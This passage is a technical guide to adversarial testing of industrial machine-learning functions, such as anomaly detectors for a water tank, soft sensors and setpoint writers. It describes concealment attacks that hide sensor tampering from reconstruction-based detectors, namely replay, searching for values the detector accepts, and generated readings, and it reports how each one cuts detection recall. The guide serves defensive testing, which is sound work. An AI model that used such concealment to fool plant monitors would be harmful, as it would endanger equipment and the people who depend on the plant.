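# Adversarial testing of industrial machine-learning functions: corrupted inputs, abnormal plant states and compromised models

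## Industrial machine-learning functions and how they can be misled

Factories, power stations and water utilities depend on operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitor and control physical equipment. OT has included machine learning for years. Models trained on recorded plant data can detect abnormal readings, estimate quantities that no instrument measures fast enough, predict breakdowns or suggest better operating temperatures. Each model needs a data feed, preprocessing, thresholds, and a person or machine that acts on its output. The term *industrial function* covers the model together with all of these.

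An industrial machine-learning function can go wrong because someone has tampered with it, a gauge has stuck, or the plant has entered a state that was not in the training data. Adversarial testing means deliberately creating these situations under controlled conditions to see how the function responds.

### The functions and where they sit

Engineers commonly use the Purdue model to sort a plant's systems into levels. Level 0 consists of sensors, valves and motors. Level 1 holds the programmable logic controllers (PLCs), small rugged computers that each regulate one part of the process. At level 2, operators supervise a process through a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system. Level 3 holds site-wide systems such as the historian, the database of past readings. Levels 4 and 5 are the business networks. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian government cybersecurity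 agencies, use these levels in their joint guidance on AI in operational technology (OT) to show where each kind of function tends to run.

An *anomaly detector* learns normal plant behaviour and raises an alarm when readings depart from it. Lightweight detectors run on the controllers at level 1, and others use SCADA data at level 2. *Failure prediction* usually sits at level 3 because it draws on aggregated historian data. The guidance describes a fictional system meant to detect generator failures 30 days ahead. The risk it names is that staff replace equipment too early, though a missed failure would presumably cost more.

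A *soft sensor* uses measurements such as temperatures, flows and pressures to estimate a quantity that is hard to measure directly. *From Physics to Machine Learning and Back* (2025) explains that physical instruments alone cannot measure many important variables. If a controller uses the estimate, an error in it changes valve positions. *Visual inspection* uses a camera and an image classifier to reject defective products. A dirty lens or a new lamp alters the classifier's input images, much as a drifting gauge alters the readings that other functions use.

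Other functions produce setpoints, the target values for variables such as temperature or pressure. Some only recommend a setpoint to an operator. Others write it directly to the controller, so a bad output can reach the equipment without anyone approving it.

*Language-model assistants* are the newest of these functions. CISA and ASD's ACSC place them mostly on business networks, working on exported data, and warn that they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". But they are moving into plants. Fu and Gabriel (2026), in *Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants*, describe an assistant that runs on site at two gas power plants, where a wrong account of what caused an event can misdirect the response to an incident. They first let a language model plan its own searches of the control logic, then replaced that with fixed search plans, which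 retrieved identical evidence on every repeated run and so made the assistant easier to test. *Foundation-Model-Based Agents in Industrial Automation* (2026) reports that most such systems still assist and support decisions. *From Detection to Action* (2026) explores language-model agents that steer a plant through a fault, when a flood of alarms can overwhelm the operators.

Many owners do not know how many of these functions can write to the equipment. The best recent figures come from *AI Threats to OT and ICS Security* (2026), a survey by Michael Hoffman for the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026) reports that 37% of organisations have deployed or are piloting AI for OT automation, production optimisation or process control. Among the operational deployments, 26% can write data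 or commands back to control systems, mostly through a cloud connection, and respondents were unsure about another 26%. Both 26% figures are shares of working deployments, not of all plants, and they rest on what respondents believed about their own systems. The uncertainty arises because one company supplies the AI platform, another hosts it, a third built the automation, and none of them documents whether the combination can send a command. A tester should therefore establish write access by examining the connection, regardless of the questionnaire answers.

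### One reading's path through a plant

The example here is an invented water-treatment plant with 40 sensors, an anomaly detector that receives all 40 readings once a second, and a tank that must not overflow. Every number given for the plant is also invented, but its size is realistic. *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2019) uses BATADAL, a simulated water network with 43 sensors, and 82 sensors from WADI, a real water-distribution testbed in Singapore.

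The water in the tank stands at 2.10 metres. A level sensor turns that height into an electrical signal, which can be wrong if the sensor drifts, sticks or loses its calibration. A PLC converts the signal to metres, decides whether the inlet pump should run, and reports the level over the network to the SCADA system. Erba and colleagues point out that many field devices are decades old and support neither authentication nor encryption. An attacker on the network can therefore replace the reported level with another value.

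Where a false value enters the system determines which components receive it. If the sensor sticks, the PLC and the detector both work from the wrong level, and the pump may keep running. If someone alters the message between the PLC and SCADA, the PLC still has the true level, and only the detector and the operators get the false one. Attackers use this point between the PLC and SCADA for concealment attacks, in which they change some readings so that a detector classifies an abnormal process as normal.

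The reading passes from SCADA to the historian, which stores it with a timestamp. A delay or broken connection here produces stale data, meaning old readings that software keeps using as if they were current. Preprocessing then aligns the 40 readings to the same second, fills gaps, often by repeating the last value, and rescales each sensor's readings using their average and standard deviation in the training data. If the tank's average level was 1.80 metres and its standard deviation was 0.20, a level of 2.10 metres becomes (2.10 − 1.80) / 0.20 = 1.5. If a mistaken or malicious edit changes the stored standard deviation from 0.20 to 2.0, the same level becomes 0.15, so a nearly full tank appears close to average in the model's input even though nobody has touched a sensor or the network.

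The model then computes the values it expects. Software subtracts these from the readings, condenses the differences into one score and compares the score with a threshold. The model's weights, the scoring code and the threshold are all stored in files, so any of them can change. Finally, an alarm goes to an operator, who may be dealing with thirty other alarms, or a command goes to an actuator. Both travel over another connection that can carry a false value.

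### How a reconstruction-based detector works

The invented plant's detector is reconstruction-based, a type that suits industry because it needs no examples of attacks. Engineers train a neural network, usually an autoencoder, only on data from normal operation. The network learns to reproduce short stretches of readings, and it does so closely when they resemble its training data. It tends to reproduce readings less accurately when they break the learned relationships, such as when a pump runs while the flow is zero. The difference between a reading and its reproduction is the *residual*.

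To get one score, the detector squares the residuals and averages them over all sensors. With *n* sensors, readings *s* and reproductions *o*, this *mean squared error* is

$$\varepsilon = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i - o_i)^2$$

The detector raises an alarm when ε exceeds a threshold. In the design that Erba and colleagues studied, the threshold is the 99.5th percentile of the training errors. *Early Fault Detection on CMAPSS with Unsupervised LSTM Autoencoders* (2026) sets it at the average training error plus a multiple, such as 2.5, of the standard deviation of those errors. Raising the multiple reduces false alarms but increases misses.

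With one score per second, a 99.5% threshold flags 0.5% of normal moments as anomalous, or 432 seconds a day, even if the plant behaves exactly as it did in training. Designers therefore average the score over a window before they raise an alarm, which delays the warning. Erba and colleagues used windows of 60 seconds on WADI and 45 minutes on BATADAL. Averaging across sensors can also hide a serious error on the one sensor that guards the tank. If the level reading in the invented plant is wrong by two standard deviations and the network reproduces the other 39 readings perfectly, the score is 2² / 40 = 0.1. Trivial errors of about 0.32 standard deviations on all 40 sensors give the same score.

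### The scores that testers report

*Recall* is the share of attack or fault moments that the detector flags. *Precision* is the share of flagged moments that belong to an attack or fault. A detector can reach perfect recall by flagging every moment, and near-perfect precision by flagging only the clearest case, so testers often combine the two in *F1*, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

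A detector's F1 score can be the same on two datasets even when its errors differ in ways that would matter to a plant manager. Before any concealment, the detector in Erba and colleagues' work had a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.60 on BATADAL, and 0.77 and 0.68 on WADI. Its F1 score was 0.72 on both. On BATADAL it missed 40% of attack moments, and 10% of the moments it flagged were false alarms. On WADI it missed 32%, and 23% of the moments it flagged were false alarms. Accuracy is even less useful than F1, since it was 0.97 on WADI despite the missed attack moments.

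*AUC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen attack moment scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, with ties counting half. It needs no threshold. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is perfect ranking. Good ranking does not guarantee usable alarms. In *Where Does Detection Fail?*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) took the residuals of five published detectors, scored them all with one common measure, and set each threshold to flag 1% of normal training data. On later normal data from SWaT, a water-treatment testbed, four of the five flagged between 78% and 80% of the moments. One of those four, NSIBF, had a fairly good AUC of 0.836.

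Testers also use mean squared error as a score. For a soft sensor, they average the squared differences between its estimates and laboratory values, so one large error weighs more than several small ones. They often report the mean absolute error as well, which doesn't give large errors this extra weight.

### Three questions behind every test

Every way of misleading a machine-learning function involves false inputs, a plant state the model was not trained on, or an installed model that is not the approved one.

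Biased, delayed or stale measurements are hard to spot because they usually look plausible when they reach a soft sensor. In *LLM-Guided Measurement Credibility Correction for Trustworthy Industrial Process Inference*, Zong, Jia and He (2026) estimate each measurement from the others and correct it only when it alone is out of line. If many measurements shift together, the method treats the shift as a real change in operation and mostly leaves them uncorrected. It cut the average prediction error by 30.7% on real test data and by 80.3% on data the researchers had corrupted themselves, which suggests that tests with planted errors can overstate the benefit on real data. An attacker who alters several sensors in a mutually consistent way produces the same pattern that the method treats as a real change. Two sensors that share an instrument can also be wrong together without an attack, a risk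 that Zong and colleagues acknowledge and try to screen out using the plant's documents.

Even with accurate inputs, a model may have no basis for judging an *abnormal state*, a real condition outside normal steady operation, such as a start-up or a failed pump. *TARD* (2025), a method for fault detection under changing conditions, separates control variables, which operators or controllers set, from the measurements that respond to them. A change in the control variables does not necessarily mean that something is wrong. Refitting a detector on recent data to update its definition of normal operation has a poor record. Shi and colleagues tried this on fifteen combinations of detector and dataset, pausing the refits while alarms ran high. Attack moments became harder to separate from normal ones in eleven combinations and easier in four. One danger is that the refitted detector treats a long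 attack as normal operation.

A laboratory test covers only the laboratory copy of the model. The copy installed in the plant depends on its own *artifacts* (the stored weights, scaling values, thresholds and code). The edit from 0.20 to 2.0 described above would leave every laboratory result unchanged, but those results would no longer apply to the installed copy.

Test results are easier to interpret when only the inputs, the plant state or the model is varied at a time. If a tester feeds false readings during a start-up to a model whose files nobody has checked, any of the three could explain a missing alarm.

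### A flat line with four explanations

One night in December 2005, a tank at the Buncefield fuel depot in England kept filling with petrol after its level display went flat at 03:05. The gauge's three alarms could not sound because the displayed level stayed below all of them, and a separate high-level switch, which should have stopped the flow, also failed. By 05:37 petrol was spilling from the roof, and the explosion that followed injured more than 40 people. *Buncefield*, the account of the causes by the British regulators (the COMAH Competent Authority), found that the gauge had stuck 14 times in a little over three months. No machine learning was involved, but a detector trained on data from those months would have had 14 flat stretches among its examples of normal operation.

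The cause there was a sensor fault. In the invented water plant, the same flat line could have at least three others.

| Why the level reading is flat | What the water is doing | What would give it away |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor fault: the gauge has stuck | Possibly rising | Inflow exceeds outflow, yet the level stays constant |
| Attack: someone sends SCADA a constant or replayed level | Possibly rising | The PLC holds a different value from SCADA; network logs contain foreign messages |
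| Real plant state: inflow equals outflow, or the pumps are off | Standing still | Flow meters and a second level instrument agree |
| Altered file: preprocessing caps or flattens the level | Possibly rising | The historian's raw value moves while the model's input does not |

Later versions of Buncefield's gauging system could compare the level with the filling data and raise an alarm on a mismatch. That check would expose a stuck gauge or a crude attack, but not an attack that also altered the flow readings to match. It also would not detect a changed file further along the path. The regulators noted that all control-room staff could change the alarm settings, which had no bearing on the accident but would have made an unauthorised change hard to trace.

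Most detectors do not identify the cause of an anomaly. Ahmed, Prakash and Zhou (2020), in *Revisiting Anomaly Detection in ICS*, show pressure readings from a water testbed in which a deliberate leak and a leak-like fault look the same to a statistical detector. They also interviewed a small group of 19 researchers, security experts and plant engineers, 18 of whom had no measure for telling an attack from a fault. The interviewees said that a suspected attack can shut a plant for hours, whereas a suspected fault often leads to maintenance while the process keeps running. Confusing the two can therefore cause a needless shutdown or leave a plant running under attack.

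Ahmed and colleagues suggest that timing might help tell faults from attacks, since faults tend to be abrupt and brief, while attacks tend to be planned and long. But Buncefield's gauge stayed flat for two and a half hours without an attack. *On Distinguishability of Anomalies as Physical Faults or Actuation Cyberattacks* (2023) also points out that an attacker can design an attack to mimic a fault. Ahmed and colleagues' other suggestion, combining process readings with network data, looks sounder. In *Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks through Combined Analysis of Cyberspace Logs*, Ahsan, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a version of it for systems that manage solar panels, batteries and similar equipment. Their method traces how a suspicious measurement travels through the control software to a command, then matches that path against logged events. They tried it on five case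 studies, including one chosen to explore how the method can still name the wrong cause.

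## Deciding what to test against and where to run the tests

Each of the 40 sensors in the hypothetical water plant can stick, drift, report late or give a false value, alone or together with others, so nobody can test every combination. A practical way to choose tests is to start with the physical harm a wrong output could cause, then work back to the inputs that could produce that output.

### Turning physical harm into a pass criterion

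For each output of the function, testers ask what would happen in the plant if that output were wrong, how soon, and what else would stop it. Operators and control engineers usually have to supply the answers, which depend on pump sizes, tank dimensions and walking distances.

Suppose the detector raises no alarm while the tank overfills. The tank covers 50 square metres, and its rim is at 3.00 metres. The PLC normally stops the inlet pump at 2.20 metres. With the outlet closed, the pump adds 30 cubic metres an hour, which raises the level by 10 millimetres a minute. If the pump fails to stop at 2.20 metres, the tank overflows 80 minutes later.

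The PLC should prevent this, even if someone falsifies the level reading on its way to SCADA. The dangerous cases are a stuck gauge, a pump that keeps running after the stop command, and an attacker who controls the PLC as well. In those cases, a separate high-level switch at 2.80 metres should cut the pump's power. A cautious team does not count on this switch, because the equivalent one at Buncefield failed when it was needed.

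That leaves the operator, who needs 25 minutes to read the alarm, walk to the tank and close the inlet valve by hand. The water rises another 250 millimetres in that time. The engineers add a margin of 150 millimetres for waves, gauge error and a slow start. The alarm must therefore sound before the true level passes

$$3.00 - 0.25 - 0.15 = 2.60 \text{ metres}$$

The water takes 40 minutes to rise from 2.20 to 2.60 metres, so the test passes if an alarm reaches the operator within 40 minutes of the true level passing 2.20 metres.

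Two detectors with the same recall can get different results on this criterion. Suppose ten overflows each last 80 minutes from 2.20 metres to the rim, and both detectors have a recall of 0.60. The first flags the last 60% of every overflow, so its alarm sounds at minute 32 and it passes. The second flags six overflows from the first minute but misses the other four, so it fails. Averaging can also delay an alarm. The 45-minute window that Erba and colleagues used on BATADAL is longer than the whole allowance here, although a large enough error would push the average over the threshold sooner. The organisers of the BATADAL competition scored entries on time to detection as well as classification accuracy, according to WaterFutures' *BATADAL (BATtle of the Attack Detection ALgorithms)*.

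False alarms need a separate criterion because they can cause needless downtime and distract operators. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise owners to find out the ratio of false alarms to true ones. In a live trial on WADI, Erba and colleagues ran their detector for seven hours without any attack, and it raised two false alarms of ten minutes each. Seven hours is too short to establish a rate, but if that rate held, operators would face about seven false alarms a day, or 2,500 a year. Staff at a plant with one real incident a year would learn to ignore the detector well before that incident happened.

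The table applies the same questions to three possible errors. The third involves another invented function, which decides when the pump should run and writes the stop level directly to the PLC.

| Wrong output | Harm | How soon | What else would stop it | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alarm while the tank overfills | Overflow | 80 minutes after the level passes 2.20 m | High-level switch (no credit given) | Alarm within 40 minutes |
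| Alarm when nothing is wrong | Wasted visits to the tank; staff ignore later alarms | Minutes for a visit, weeks for lost trust | A second level instrument that operators can check | At most one false alarm a week |
| Stop level set too high | Overflow without anyone's approval | 80 minutes after the level passes 2.20 m | A limit in the PLC; high-level switch (no credit given) | Never writes a stop level above 2.40 m, whatever the inputs |

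The third criterion is the strictest because the function acts without a person in between. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that problems in such systems can escalate before operators notice them. They also advise owners to set thresholds at which the plant returns to control without AI. The 2.40-metre limit could serve as a test criterion before installation and as a trigger for this fallback afterwards.

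### What the attacker can reach and know

A test with deliberately false data needs an attacker model, which is a written statement of what the imagined attacker can read and change, what they know about the machine-learning model, and whether they can query it. A claim that a detector "withstood attack" means little without this statement.

Some of these assumptions can rest on evidence about real attackers. NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), an August advisory, reports that attackers are probing Siemens controllers in the United States with AI-generated scripts disguised as legitimate monitoring tools. The most heavily targeted sectors include manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals and food. The advisory does not name the attackers, but Infosecurity Magazine considers them likely to be linked to the suspected Iranian state-backed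 hackers who were reported earlier that month to have targeted water systems in several states.

According to the agencies, AI dramatically reduces the expertise and time that such scripts require, so a test plan should not leave out an attack because few people could write the code for it. Attackers also seem to be collecting knowledge of particular plants. NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA assess that attackers are using read access to understand their targets and prepare for later write operations. Testers can therefore reasonably assume that an attacker has recorded normal readings before changing any. The attacker may not need many. Erba and colleagues trained a concealment method on 16 hours of normal data from WADI, and it cut the detector's recall from 0.68 to 0.24 when the attacker controlled all the sensors.

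The targeted models include safety controllers, and the agencies list manipulation of safety interlocks and emergency shutdown systems among the possible harms. This affects which other barriers can be relied on to stop an overflow. An attacker on the network cannot reach a high-level switch with its own wire to the pump's power supply, but may be able to reach one that works through a networked controller. A barrier that counts as protection in a test of sensor faults may therefore not count in a test of attacks.

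The advisory describes preparation for attacks on controllers. It supports assumptions about attackers' skill and access, but not estimates of how often anyone would try to deceive a machine-learning function.

Erba and colleagues distinguish three levels of access to sensor values. An attacker who has compromised the SCADA system can read and change every value. One who has compromised a single substation and can listen to all the traffic can read every value but change only that substation's. The weakest attacker can read and change only one substation's values. Their model leaves out attacks on the historian or on the computer that runs the detector. Testers who follow it need to add those separately, since an attacker might well tamper with stored data. Three of the four attack campaigns in *ProvICS* (Shibbir and Tosh, 2026), a dataset of attacks on a simulated chemical reactor, include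 tampering with the historian. In one of these campaigns, altered control logic keeps pushing the process towards unsafe conditions after the attacker has left the network, so an attacker model should also cover effects that outlast the intrusion.

A *white-box* attacker knows the detector's design, weights and thresholds. A *black-box* attacker, as Erba and colleagues use the term, knows only the general type of detector. Real attackers can fall between the two. For example, someone who buys the same commercial product learns its design but not the weights trained on the plant's data.

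Attacks on online image classifiers often rely on repeated queries, in which the attacker submits an altered image, looks at the answer and adjusts the image. A plant detector gives an outsider no such answer, and each failed attempt may set off an alarm. Erba and colleagues therefore rule out queries for the black-box attacker, but their white-box attacker can run as many trials as needed on a copy of the detector. Before assuming that queries are impossible, testers should find out who holds copies of the installed model, including the supplier, the integrator and any cloud host.

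The results on WADI show how much these assumptions matter. The detector's recall there was 0.68 before any concealment. Each row below uses the same detector and the same physical attacks. A replay attack feeds the monitoring system earlier normal readings.

| Concealment method | Can read | Can change | Knows the detector | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of old readings | All sensors | All sensors | No | 0.07 |
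| Replay of old readings | One PLC's sensors | One PLC's sensors | No | 0.64 |
| Search for values that the detector accepts | All sensors | One PLC's sensors | Yes | 0.12 |
| Neural network trained on normal readings | All sensors | One PLC's sensors | No | 0.36 |
| Neural network trained on normal readings | One PLC's sensors | One PLC's sensors | No | 0.45 |

Full replay defeats this detector, but replay limited to one PLC is almost harmless. Each result holds only for the attacker the test assumed, so a report of either test has to specify that attacker.

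### Why the limits should follow the plant network

The limits on which sensor values the attacker can write should match how the plant connects its sensors. WADI has three PLCs for 103 networked sensors, and Erba and colleagues point out that in a real distribution network the pumping stations can be kilometres from the reservoir. An attacker who breaks into one PLC can write the values of all the sensors connected to it, but no others.

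In the invented plant, four PLCs share the 40 sensors. The tank's PLC handles nine of them, including the level, inlet flow, outlet flow and pump status. An attacker who controls that PLC can make all nine readings consistent with a pump that is off. But another PLC handles the pressure in the supply main, which still shows that the pump is running. The detector has a fair chance of detecting the contradiction, and the test should show whether it does. A sensible plan has one set of tests for each PLC and one in which the attacker controls SCADA and all 40 values. Testers can add a worst case by choosing whichever sensors make the attack most effective, as Erba and colleagues also did. This gives a useful bound, even if no single break-in would give an attacker access to that combination of sensors.

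Research on image classifiers usually assumes instead that the attacker can change every pixel, but only by an amount too small for a person to notice. In the invented plant, this might mean changing all 40 readings by up to a tenth of a standard deviation each. The level has a standard deviation of 0.20 metres, so its reading could change by at most 20 millimetres, far too little to hide an overflow. To display 2.10 metres when the water stands at 2.90, the attacker has to change one reading by 800 millimetres, or four standard deviations. An image-style test would exclude this change, even though it assumes the attacker has access to every PLC in the plant.

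The readings must also be consistent with each other. Nearby pixels can vary fairly freely, but a pump is either on or off, and if it is off, its speed must read zero. Changing each value slightly and separately can break these relationships, which makes the false readings easier to detect than a careful attacker's would be. An attacker on WADI also has to produce each set of false readings within a second, without knowing what the process will do next, while someone altering a stored photograph has no such deadline.

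The image assumption still has some value for visual inspection if the attacker can access the images passing between the camera and the classifier. Elsewhere, the number of sensors the attacker can reach is a better limit on the attack than the size of the change.

### What each test setting can show

Researchers commonly test on recorded data because doing so is cheap, repeatable and harmless. The main weakness is that recorded data cannot change in response to the function under test.

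A recording can't show how a plant would respond to a function's output, because its readings are already fixed. In the rig that Shibbir and Tosh built, by contrast, a PLC repeatedly reads the sensors, works out the actuator settings and sends them to the process, which changes the next readings. Suppose testers replay last March's data to the invented pump-scheduling function and falsify the level reading, and the function writes a stop level of 2.90 metres. In the plant, the pump would keep running past 2.20 metres, and the function would receive new readings, which might lead it to correct its mistake or make it worse. In the recording, the pump still stops at 2.20 metres, as it did in March. The test has found a bad output, but it can't show whether an overflow would have followed.

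Testing on recorded data is less of a limitation for an anomaly detector with no write access, because its score does not move a valve. But an alarm normally leads an operator to act, and the recording does not include that action.

| Setting | Do outputs change later readings? | Good for | Cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | No | Comparing detectors on identical inputs; repeating a test after a change | Closed-loop effects; operators' responses |
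| Process simulator | Yes | Overflows and other harm that nobody can risk in reality; thousands of repetitions | Anything that the simulator leaves out or gets wrong |
| Hardware-in-the-loop rig | Yes | Controller timing, communication and built-in limits | Physical behaviour missing from the simulated part |
| Passive running beside the live plant | No | False alarms, late data and real changes in operation | Harm from the function's own outputs; attacks that nobody launches |
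| Live plant | Yes | The installed function with its real equipment and staff | Dangerous cases, because nobody may create them |

A *process simulator* calculates how the plant would respond to each command, which restores the loop. The simulated tank can overflow repeatedly without damaging anything, but the results are only as reliable as the simulator. Malikussaid and Sutiyo (2025), in *Autonomous Cyber Resilience via a Co-Evolutionary Arms Race*, warn that a digital twin, a simulator meant to mirror one particular plant, becomes less accurate as equipment wears or the process changes. A simple check is to feed last month's pump commands into the simulator and compare the tank levels it calculates with the recorded ones. If they differ by 100 millimetres after 40 minutes, the simulator's error takes up two-thirds of the 150-millimetre margin in the tank criterion.

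A *hardware-in-the-loop* rig connects a real controller to a simulated process. It can expose problems that a pure simulation might miss, such as a command that arrives after the controller has finished its cycle. The controller should resemble the one in the plant. Shibbir and Tosh used a Raspberry Pi, a small general-purpose computer, running open-source PLC software. Their rig is easy to reproduce, but its delays are a poor guide to those of a commercial controller.

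In *passive running*, the function receives live data but its outputs go only to a log. This is a good way to test the criterion of one false alarm a week, because the data include the cleaning, repairs and odd night-time demand that test datasets tend to lack. Passive running also suits the connection that CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend, in which the plant pushes data out and the AI system gets no lasting access back in. Testers can falsify readings in the copy that goes to the detector while the controllers and operators keep the true ones, but they can't let a dangerous physical event unfold to see whether the alarm comes in time.

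Tests on a live physical process are possible where the process exists for research. Erba and colleagues ran a trial on WADI, training the detector on 15 hours of readings from 62 sensors. They then repeated five physical manipulations from the WADI dataset, each lasting between 1 and 22 minutes. The detector caught four of them, but it caught none when the researchers added simulated false readings to conceal the manipulations, using either of two methods. The trial showed that the false readings could be computed fast enough on a running process. However, the researchers assumed an attacker who controlled all the sensors, and they did not break into the network to insert the readings.

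*Critical Infrastructure Security Showdown (CISS)* describes a broader exercise at the Singapore University of Technology and Design (SUTD), in which invited red teams attack the SWaT plant while it is running. The 2019 event lasted four days. People choose and adapt these attacks, so they can present a detector with situations that a scripted test can't. A water company serving a town could not allow this on its live plant. Tests there would have to keep to steps that its operating procedures already permit, such as switching the function off at an agreed time.

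The advisory guidance that CISA and ASD's ACSC jointly published in December 2025 recommends an order for using such settings. Owners should begin on infrastructure built for testing, where simple, low-fidelity tests allow quick repetition. As the system matures, they should move to more realistic equipment outside production, including hardware in the loop. The system should enter production for further tests only after sufficient testing on that equipment. Virtual controllers can speed up the work where physical effects do not matter. Owners who rely on a supplier's tests should ask which operating systems and protocols those tests depended on.

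The guidance does not define "sufficient", but a plant can do so with its own pass criteria. The invented plant's detector would have to meet the 40-minute limit in the simulator and again on the rig before it received live data. It would then have to meet the false-alarm limit in passive running before operators saw its alarms. Testing in this order also protects the plant from the tests. Realistic tests need real plant data, but the agencies advise against exposing production data in test environments, so the test system needs its own access controls.

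### The common test beds and datasets

Public datasets let testers try their methods and compare detectors before they have enough data of their own. None includes the invented plant's tank or its operator's 25-minute response, so testers can't use them to determine whether a detector meets the 40-minute criterion. Much of the research on industrial detectors uses the six datasets below.

| Dataset | Where the readings come from | Variables | Normal operation | Attacks or faults |
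|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT (2015 recording) | Small working water-treatment plant | 51 | 7 days | 41 attacks in 4 days |
| WADI | Working water-distribution test bed | 123 | 14 days | 15 attacks in 2 days |
| BATADAL | Simulated water network | 43 | 1 year | 14 attacks in about 9 months |
| HAI 23.05 | Laboratory boiler, turbine and water rigs, joined by a simulator | 86 | 249 hours | 52 attacks in 79 hours |
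| ProvICS | Simulated reactor with a physical controller | 22, plus computer and network records | 48 hours | 32 attack events in 22 hours |
| Tennessee Eastman | Simulated chemical plant | 52 | One fault-free set | 21 faults, no attacks |

SWaT is a six-stage treatment plant that produces about 19 litres of water a minute. Its readings contain real noise and delays, but the plant is far smaller than a town's. For the original dataset, Goh, Adepu and colleagues started the plant from empty and ran it without a break for 11 days. The normal data now comes in two versions. According to SUTD's *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)*, the first includes 30 minutes in which the plant was draining a tank, and the second leaves them out. A detector trained on the first version has maintenance among its examples of normal operation, so a test report should name the version used. SUTD has since added other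 recordings, including 136 hours of attack-free operation from 2017 and a short set from 2019 with six attacks.

*WADI* also comes from physical equipment. SUTD's *Water Distribution (WaDi)* records that the plant was unstable at times and that the university later removed the affected readings from the normal data. A catalogue entry on Ecosyste.ms lists a gap of about 73 hours in the training data. If software joins the readings on either side of the gap, the detector receives a sudden jump that never happened in the plant. SUTD ran both plants for 105 hours in December 2023 and held one WADI flow at zero to avoid triggering a faulty sensor, so even a dataset that SUTD describes as clean can contain an artificial operating condition.

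*BATADAL* simulates C-Town, a network based on a real, medium-sized water system. Its full year of normal operation covers far more variation in demand than two weeks on a test bed, but the data lack the irregularities of real instruments. Some readings in the original attack files have already been altered to hide the attacks. Erba and colleagues wanted to add their own concealment, so they recreated the attacks without it, using an open-source simulation toolbox. Their version has one reading every 15 minutes, which is too coarse for the tank criterion because a 40-minute allowance would contain only two or three readings.

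The HAI dataset comes from a South Korean laboratory with three physical rigs, which use commercial control systems from Emerson, GE and Siemens (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2023, *HAI Dataset*). A simulator of steam-turbine and pumped-storage power generation links the rigs, so a disturbance in one can affect another. The releases differ enough that a score on HAI means little without the version number. The first release has 59 variables and 38 attacks, while version 23.05 has 86 variables and 52 attacks. From the baseline scores in two competitions, Shin and colleagues estimate that version 22.04 is about four times harder than version 21.03.

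*ProvICS* is the newest of the six. It combines process readings with records of what programs did on the supervisory computer and the controller, and with the network messages between them. It is therefore suitable for testing whether such records help tell an attack from a fault. It covers only one rig and four attack campaigns. *Recording-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal OT Intrusion Detection* (Ozbek, El-Khatib and Yang, 2026) found that the released network records lack the values written to the controller, so a detector can learn from them that a command was sent but not which value it carried. Normal and attack data also come from separate recordings, which can inflate a detector's score.

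The *Tennessee Eastman* process is a standard simulated chemical plant with a reactor, separator, stripper, compressor and mixer. Labbaf-Khaniki, Manthouri and Ajami (2024) explain in *Twin Transformer using Gated Dynamic Learnable Attention mechanism for Fault Detection* that its faults 3, 9 and 15 are the hardest to detect because they look much like normal operation. A good average over all 21 faults can hide failure on these three. The stored dataset records most variables every three minutes. Like any recording, it cannot respond to the function being tested, but testers who run the simulator itself can connect the function to it and see how the process responds.

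Attacks are far more frequent in the attack recordings than any plant should expect. SWaT has about ten a day, and HAI 23.05 has one every hour and a half. If a detector caught most of the attacks and raised one false alarm a day, most of its alarms on SWaT's attack days would be real. In a plant that suffers one attack in ten years, the same detector would raise about 3,650 false alarms per attack.

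## Testing with faulty, late and missing data

Sensors often go wrong without being attacked, and a plant's records usually show how. To test how a machine-learning function handles such faults, engineers corrupt some readings in a stretch of real plant data in a controlled way, then compare the function's output with its output on the intact data.

### From maintenance records to test cases

Work orders show which instruments staff have replaced or recalibrated, and the error found at each recalibration gives a realistic size for drift. The historian's data show how long faults last. For example, a short query can find every period in which the recorded tank level stayed constant for ten minutes while water was flowing in. Operators can describe faults that nobody wrote down, and any fault they have a workaround for belongs on the test list. At Buncefield, staff had learned to time tank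 filling with alarm clocks because the gauge kept sticking, according to the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC).

Each fault then needs a size, a duration and a starting time. If the invented water plant's records show level errors of up to 60 millimetres and flat stretches of five minutes to three hours, reasonable test sizes for the level error are 30, 60 and 120 millimetres. The largest is twice the worst recorded error because records contain only the faults that someone noticed. A plant without records can use published ranges. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2026) collects several, including constant errors of 1.2% to 60% of the nominal value in aerospace sensors. That range is so wide that it is only a starting point for a water gauge.

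The tester changes the inputs and leaves the correct answer alone. The correct answer is the laboratory value for a soft sensor and what the plant did next for a forecaster. If the tester also corrupted the answer, a model that copied the sensor's error would get a perfect score. The comparison run without the fault must use the same model, settings and time periods, so that any difference in the results comes from the injected fault.

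Testers of an anomaly detector compare alarms instead of prediction errors, and must decide beforehand whether each fault should raise an alarm. A level gauge that sticks during filling should raise one, but a noisy thermometer in the pump house perhaps should not. The thermometer test needs a second run, with the noise present during a recorded leak, to check whether the noise hides the leak.

### Value, timing and availability faults

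Windmann and colleagues' benchmark, SensorFault-Bench, defines eight faults precisely enough to reproduce. *Value faults* change the readings, *timing faults* change when events appear to happen, and *availability faults* remove information. A severity between 0 and 1 sets the strength of each fault. The table gives each fault's strongest setting and its effect on the invented tank's level reading, which averages 1.80 metres with a standard deviation of 0.20 metres.

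| Fault | At severity 1 | On the tank's level reading |
|---|---|---|
| Drift (value) | Constant offset of 0.75 standard deviations | Reads 150 mm too high |
| Attenuation (value) | Distance from the average shrinks to a quarter | 2.20 m reads as 1.90 m |
| Noise (value) | Random error with a standard deviation of 1 | Typical error of 200 mm |
| Spike (value) | One reading jumps by 7.5 standard deviations | 2.10 m briefly reads as 3.60 m |
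| TimeStretch (timing) | Half the input window runs at a fifth of its true speed | A rise of 10 mm a minute looks like 2 mm |
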